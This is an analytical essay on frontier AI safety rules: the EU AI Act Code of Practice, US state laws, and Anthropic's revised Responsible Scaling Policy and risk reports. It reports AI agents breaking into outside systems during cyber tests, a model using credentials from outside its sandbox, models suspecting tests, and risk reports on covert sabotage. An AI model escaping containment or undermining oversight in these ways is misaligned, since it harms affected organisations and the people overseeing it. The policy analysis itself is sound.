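For each of the four main risks, a company has to define measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It must leave a safety margin for later improvements, weak elicitation and safeguards that attackers get around. If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not proceed until it has dealt with that risk, for instance by adding safeguards or restricting access.

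The company chooses how much risk to accept. CSET argues that setting the criteria in advance stops companies from adjusting them to suit a release. The Code makes such adjustments harder but does not rule them out. A company does not have to finalize its first framework until two weeks before the model goes on the market, by which time testers may have most of their results. It can also revise the framework later, but it must explain the change in a log and give the Commission's AI Office the new version within five business days.

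The company explains its decision in a Model Report, which includes:

- why it considers the risks acceptable, and what would make that reasoning fail
- all the evaluation results needed to understand the risks
- at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- any available reports from outside evaluators

The company must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full version up to 15 business days later, as long as it provides an interim report that covers the reasons for release. The Office may therefore have no time to study the evidence before people start using the model.

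The public sees less, because companies publish summaries of their reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET criticises this limit.

### Relief for similar models

A company can face lighter requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must normally have completed a full assessment, but a model already on the market when the Commission published the Code in July 2025 can also be used if the company has no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Claude Opus 4 could qualify as a reference even though Anthropic tested it before the Code existed.

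To count as similar with regard to a particular risk, the new model has to meet three conditions:

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause that harm.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference on suitable quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
3. The company knows of no other difference, such as new tools or weaker safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

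If a model qualifies, the company does not need outside evaluators before release. It also does not have to give outside researchers free access to the model afterwards, update its report every six months or publish a summary. It still has to carry out its own risk assessment, reusing earlier work where it can.

The second condition is much stricter than Anthropic's old 4x trigger, but the Code is unclear on whether a model that used the relief can become the reference for the next one. If it can, small gains could add up over several releases.

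### A flagship and an update

Suppose a company trains a new flagship model and, three months after its release, finetunes it to produce a small update. On quick tests, the flagship scores 71 in biology and 64 in cyber security. The update scores 70 in cyber security, with no change in biology or the other two areas. The company's next cyber risk tier begins at 75, and the company justified the flagship's release partly by its distance from that tier.

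The update has covered more than half of that distance, so the company has good reason to think that its old justification no longer holds for cyber security. The Code then requires a new assessment and an updated report before release.

| | Flagship | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Quick tests | At each trigger point during development | After the extra training, if the company's framework makes this a trigger |
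| Full assessment | All four main risks and any others the company identifies | Cyber security again, with earlier work reused for the rest |
| Outside evaluators | For every risk, unless an exception applies | For cyber security only |
| Testing time | About 20 business days for most evaluations | About the same for the new cyber evaluations |
| Report | New Model Report, due by release | Updated report, finished before release and sent to the AI Office within five business days |

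If the cyber score had stayed at 64 and nothing else had changed, the company could have released the update without a new full assessment or report. This assumes that the update is a version of the same model. If the company placed it on the market as a new model, it would have to do a full assessment of that model, but it could reuse most of the earlier work and would not need outside evaluators.

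### What the Commission can do

The AI Office began enforcing these rules on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Christoph describes three powers that are designed to escalate. The Office can demand documents and information. If these are not enough, or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate a model itself and require access to it, including its source code. It can also order a company to reduce a risk and, in the most extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

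Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that ignoring a request for information or answering it misleadingly can lead to the same fine.

The Office may not have enough people to check many models closely. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most advanced models as small, and qualified outside evaluators as even scarcer. The Code's chairs had asked for a safety unit of 100 people, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

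The Commission used its new powers within a month. In late August it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Some requests concerned safety testing. The Commission asked what access companies give outside evaluators and how they follow up on the evaluators' recommendations, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts with AI Lab Security Requests*.

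The Commission's enquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI concern accidents during testing. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cyber tests. According to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* (2026), the testing company Irregular had misconfigured its environment and left Claude with real internet access. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that both developers had told the Commission about their incidents before making them public.

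The Commission has since sent each company two requests for information, and received their replies on November 24. On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. The Commission has not fined either company.

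### Does the Act cover testing before release?

Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies to these accidents, because they happened during tests. Article 2(8), in the copy kept by the Emerging Technology Observatory, exempts research, testing and development on AI models before companies place them on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models in research or development before that point. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, the Act therefore regulates only models on the EU market.

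Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires companies to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. *Recital 114*, part of the Act's explanatory text, calls for evaluating a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". These passages suggest that the Act's requirements cover at least some of what happens before release.

One way to reconcile them is to read the duty as taking legal effect when a company releases a model, by which time it must have done the tests. A company that released an untested model would then break the law, even though the tests belonged to an earlier stage. This reading fits most of the text, but it would not cover an accident with a model the company never released.

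A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* proposed a different boundary. The Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but it considers the Act applicable if a model escapes the test and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. This is sensible policy, because an escaped model can do as much damage as a released one. But it is harder to justify under Article 2(8), which depends on whether a company has placed the model on the market, not on what the model has done.

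The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Neither company meant its tests to reach real systems, so this limit probably does not help the Commission.

The Commission's case would be stronger for any model already on sale when the accident happened, since the exemption covers only work done before a model goes on sale. People familiar with the enquiries told Bloomberg that the accidents could also count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Both companies promised in the Code to assess risks throughout development, but a voluntary code cannot widen the scope of the Act. If the companies win this argument, the Act will require tests before release but will not cover the harm those tests can cause.

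### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, reduce that risk, and use outside evaluators. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

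A large developer must also publish a transparency report no later than the day it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report summarises the company's risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. SB 53 does not prescribe any test or minimum testing period, or set a level of risk that would prevent a release.

The law does, however, require companies to follow their own published frameworks. If a company promises an uplift study for every new flagship model, skipping one could lead to a civil penalty of up to $1 million, which gives companies a reason to promise less. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

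In the invented example, the flagship would need a transparency report in California, while the update would need one only if it counted as a substantial modification. The company's framework would determine whether either model needed new tests.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. The amended law, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, will require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report on new models by the time they release them. Like California's law, it will not prescribe particular capability tests. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents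 in California.

No US federal law requires developers to test models for dangerous capabilities before release. The federal government relies on voluntary agreements instead. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release.

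## When tests can no longer rule a threshold out

A test can show that a model is below a capability threshold only while the model does badly on it. As models improve, they pass the cut-off and then approach the maximum score, which is known as saturation. Testers can then no longer use the test to judge how far a model is from the threshold, or how much it has improved on the previous model.

Suppose a test has 40 tasks, and each generation of models fails half as often as the one before.

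| Generation | Failure rate | Tasks solved | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 24 | – |
| 2 | 20% | 32 | 8 |
| 3 | 10% | 36 | 4 |
| 4 | 5% | 38 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.5% | 39 | 1 |

Every generation halves the failures, but the last one gains a single task, which bad luck or one faulty answer key could hide.

Passing a test also becomes weaker evidence that a model is dangerous. In an earlier example, a pass raised the chance that a model was dangerous from 20% to 28%. If models improve until 99% of dangerous ones and 95% of harmless ones pass, a pass raises that chance only to 21%. Testers can write harder tests, but these usually need longer and more realistic tasks, which take more time to build, run and grade.

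### Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

Anthropic ran into this problem with its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It had ruled the threshold out by showing that models could not do a wide range of software tasks lasting several hours. Once models can do such tasks, that argument fails, and the company has to judge whether a model could do the whole job, which includes choosing what to try next and noticing when a week's results are wrong.

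Anthropic warned in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 that this threshold was getting harder to rule out with confidence. In February 2026 it determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that such decisions required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

One of those assessments was the survey of 16 technical staff, in which five people (31%) at first suggested that Opus 4.6 could soon reach the threshold but none did in the end. Such a large change shows that the result depends on how the company asks the question. The sample was also small. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random, they could all have given the same answer while about one in six of its technical staff disagreed. Everyone surveyed also worked for Anthropic, which wanted to release the model.

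Anthropic did not want to rely on such judgments alone. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. These reports examine whether a model might secretly undermine people's work and what would stop it. Anthropic published the Opus 4.6 report on February 10, 2026.

This was a sensible workaround, because a wrong answer about the threshold would have done less damage. Anthropic's Opus models already had the ASL-3 security that crossing the threshold would have required, and the sabotage report included much of the same material as the written case that the policy also called for.

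### Risk Reports replace the two tiers

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy. Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, and the latest version, 3.4, on July 8. Neither includes a preliminary or comprehensive assessment. Anthropic still tests new models and describes the results in system cards, but the policy now centres on Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months rather than with each release.

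A Risk Report covers all models publicly available on a chosen date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. It also covers some models in internal use, including any that Anthropic is using for large-scale research without human involvement. For each type of threat, the company must give its evidence and safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and say whether it believes it has crossed a threshold. It must then explain whether the benefits of its models justify the overall risk.

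Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August gives an example of such an argument. Its case on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, consists of eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do much harm unnoticed. The report also lists ways the argument could be wrong, for example if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks.

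Each report must also describe where the company's practice departed from what the previous report described. The August edition disclosed that Anthropic had left its biological weapons filters off for 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Anthropic downgraded its own February verdict as a result. Capability tests would not have exposed this failure, so the wider scope of the reports is an improvement.

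The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report, then share it with the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Board and the Trust have to approve a report explicitly only if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the danger anyway. The 2025 policy did not require their approval for any release.

Anthropic has to obtain an outside review only if a report meets two conditions:

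- It covers a "highly capable" model, which means one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the current threshold for automated AI research.
- The public version leaves out so much that readers could not meaningfully judge the company's conclusions.

The Trust can request a review at other times. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they see the report with only legally necessary redactions. They have about 30 days to comment and can publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information.

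Not all of the first reviews met these standards. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report for METR and described their work as relatively lightweight. They saw the internal report but no other evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it, and it redacted nothing. The policy did not yet require a full review, so Anthropic broke no rule, but a review whose publication the company can veto is a weaker check than the policy describes.

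### The old trigger and the new one

Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. This rule is the closest thing to the old preliminary assessment.

| | 2025 policy | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers more work | A 4x increase in effective compute, or six months of improvements | A model that is "significantly more capable" |
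| Comparison | The last model to have had a comprehensive assessment | Every model whose risks Anthropic has analysed in public |
| Who judges | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| What has to follow | A comprehensive assessment | A published analysis of the model's risks |
| If the evidence is unclear | Anthropic treats the model as though it had crossed the threshold | No general rule |
| If a model has crossed a threshold | No release without the required safeguards | Anthropic follows its own plans and must delay only in certain competitive situations |

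The new trigger has no numerical cutoff and a weaker point of comparison. A system card counts as a public analysis, and Anthropic normally publishes one with each new model, so in practice it can compare a model with its immediate predecessor. A series of modest updates could therefore add up to a large advance without any of them being "significantly more capable". The old choice of comparison model prevented this. The next Risk Report would still have to cover all the updates, so the gap can last six months at most.

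The new rule is broader in another respect. If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater misalignment or automated-research risks than any model it has analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, even if it never plans to sell the model. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which examined Claude Mythos Preview in April, is an early example of a separate analysis.

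### Anthropic's reasons

In announcing its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic wrote that its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Models had clearly approached some thresholds, but the science of evaluation was too immature to settle whether they had crossed them. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity". The company added that its uncertainty had weakened the case for action by others, and that governments had moved slowly.

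The other main reason was competition. Anthropic argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also feared that it could not meet its higher safety levels alone. It cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, describes the strictest of its own security levels as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 loosely enough to meet it easily, but thought this would defeat the purpose.

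Neither reason is enough alone. Immature science is a good reason to stop relying on fixed tests, as Anthropic had already done in 2024, but not to drop the burden of proof. That rule exists for cases in which the evidence is unclear, and it had worked well for Opus 4. The competitive situation Anthropic fears "has not yet arisen", according to the new policy, and the old policy already had an exception for a reckless rival.

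The two reasons are stronger together. A rule that requires safeguards whenever there is doubt works if doubt is rare or the safeguards are cheap, but Anthropic expected doubt to become normal and the next safeguards to be very expensive or impossible. This is a fair argument for changing the rule at the higher levels, though it does not show that Anthropic had to give up every firm condition on release.

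### What critics say Anthropic gave up

According to GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin argues that version 3 of the policy abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* presents this criticism and a reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei listed decisions that had disadvantaged the company, including its strict biology filters and a delay to Mythos.

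The wording of the policies mostly supports Calvin. Anthropic opens the 2025 edition by describing it as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. In version 3.4, it recommends strong safeguards for the whole industry but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Amodei's examples show that the company is sometimes willing to make sacrifices, but those decisions were voluntary and nobody can hold the company to them.

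Some commitments remain. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against known chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. It also promises to delay development and release as needed in two situations, both of which involve highly capable models:

- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, for as long as it keeps a significant lead.
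- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It must then match their protections.

Neither situation covers a close race in which some competitors are careless, the case that most worries people who want a binding rule. The first situation also looks unlikely. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei has said that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

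Critics also say that Anthropic has removed a condition outsiders could check, which is only partly true of the trigger, because outsiders could never check the 4x rule. The greater loss is the required response to a bad or unclear result. Anyone could see whether Anthropic had ruled out a threshold and, if not, whether it had announced the stronger safeguards before release. Under version 3.4, Anthropic can describe a serious danger in a Risk Report, explain why the benefits outweigh it, and comply fully with the policy.

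### How Anthropic argued for releasing Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released its newest model on November 9, 2026, in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong cyber and biology safeguards, and vetted organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions.

Anthropic no longer tries to show that its best models could not help a beginner make a known biological weapon. In September it judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could provide such help, and applied safeguards accordingly. The open question in biology is now whether a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

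Anthropic studied expert teams using Mythos 5.2 to work on difficult biological problems. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main results from the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier. But no team's report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but bad at judging whether an idea was new or which technical details mattered. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the threshold.

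Mowshowitz agreed but complained that Anthropic had not said what higher number would have changed its mind. This is a serious gap because the estimate of time saved rose by almost 80% between two releases, and without a cut-off set in advance, the company could call each such rise another modest improvement.

Anthropic rated the misalignment risk of Mythos 5.2 as low. It tested the model in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed test environment. Most scenarios could be solved only by escaping it. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). However, its outputs expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of earlier Claude models, which makes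 the improvement harder to interpret.

The rest of the argument used the August Risk Report as a baseline and described what had changed. The new model had stronger covert capabilities, which weakened some of the eight claims, but Anthropic considered the remaining evidence sufficient. Mowshowitz feared that this method would let the company dismiss each small change. As with the old preliminary assessment, a mistake in the August baseline would carry over to every model compared with it. Anthropic does sometimes revise the baseline, though, and had raised its rating from "very low" to "low" after the summer's accidents in cyber tests.

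### Crossing a threshold by expectation

The AI-research threshold was the hardest to judge. Under version 3.4, Anthropic crosses it if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also crosses it if AI progress reaches double its earlier pace, plausibly in large part because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to speed up progress further.

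Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, effective compute normally grows 9x in a year, through 3x more computing power and 3x better algorithms. At double the pace, it would grow 81x (9 × 9) in a year.

Anthropic changed this definition twice as it approached the threshold. Under the February version, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. An April revision clarified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. The July revision specified that the threshold is not crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July change is reasonable if the aim is to detect runaway acceleration, but it took effect only a week before July 15, the date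 METR's review of the August report focuses on.

The August report concluded that the acceleration was less than twofold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by July 15. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. In the policy's example, that means growth of about 76x a year, compared with 81x for a twofold acceleration. No current measurement is precise enough to distinguish the two. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold in July.

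In September Anthropic wrote that its internal measures for Opus 5.5 did not show a sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. The system card for Mythos 5.2 gives the same conclusion, "though this assessment is uncertain". Mowshowitz cites an estimated acceleration of 1.88 times, with a plausible range from 1.62 to 2.28. When analysts refitted the data 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or more.

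Those 32 results are far from ruling out that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, though they do not mean a 32% chance that it had, because AI must also be a major cause of the acceleration. Under the old burden of proof, Anthropic would probably have had to act as though it had crossed the threshold. Under version 3.4, Anthropic instead considers the threshold met "if we determine" that it is, so it can treat a close case as not meeting the threshold.

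One day after the release, Anthropic announced in a revised prospectus, which it must file with US regulators before selling shares to the public, that it had met the threshold after all. It based this determination on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The two statements are compatible because the policy applies when Anthropic will "observe or expect" a doubling. Relying on expectations is also cautious, since test scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is done.

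However, outsiders cannot check the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and interviews, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. Both concerns are legitimate, but the public has to rely on METR's summary of what it saw.

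Once the threshold is met, the policy calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive records of AI development, systematic alignment tests and better searches for jailbreaks. Meeting it did not oblige Anthropic to withdraw a model or stop training. It is less clear whether the next Risk Report needs a full outside review, because that duty depends on whether a particular model has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic based its determination on models it does not yet have.

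On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. According to Mathur, Amodei described this as a proactive step and not a response to any incident. Amodei also called for laws that would require independent testing and let regulators block a release, or even internal use, if the risk was unacceptable. Such laws would bring back a binding condition on release and apply it to Anthropic's American competitors too, which would partly answer the company's main objection to making that promise alone.
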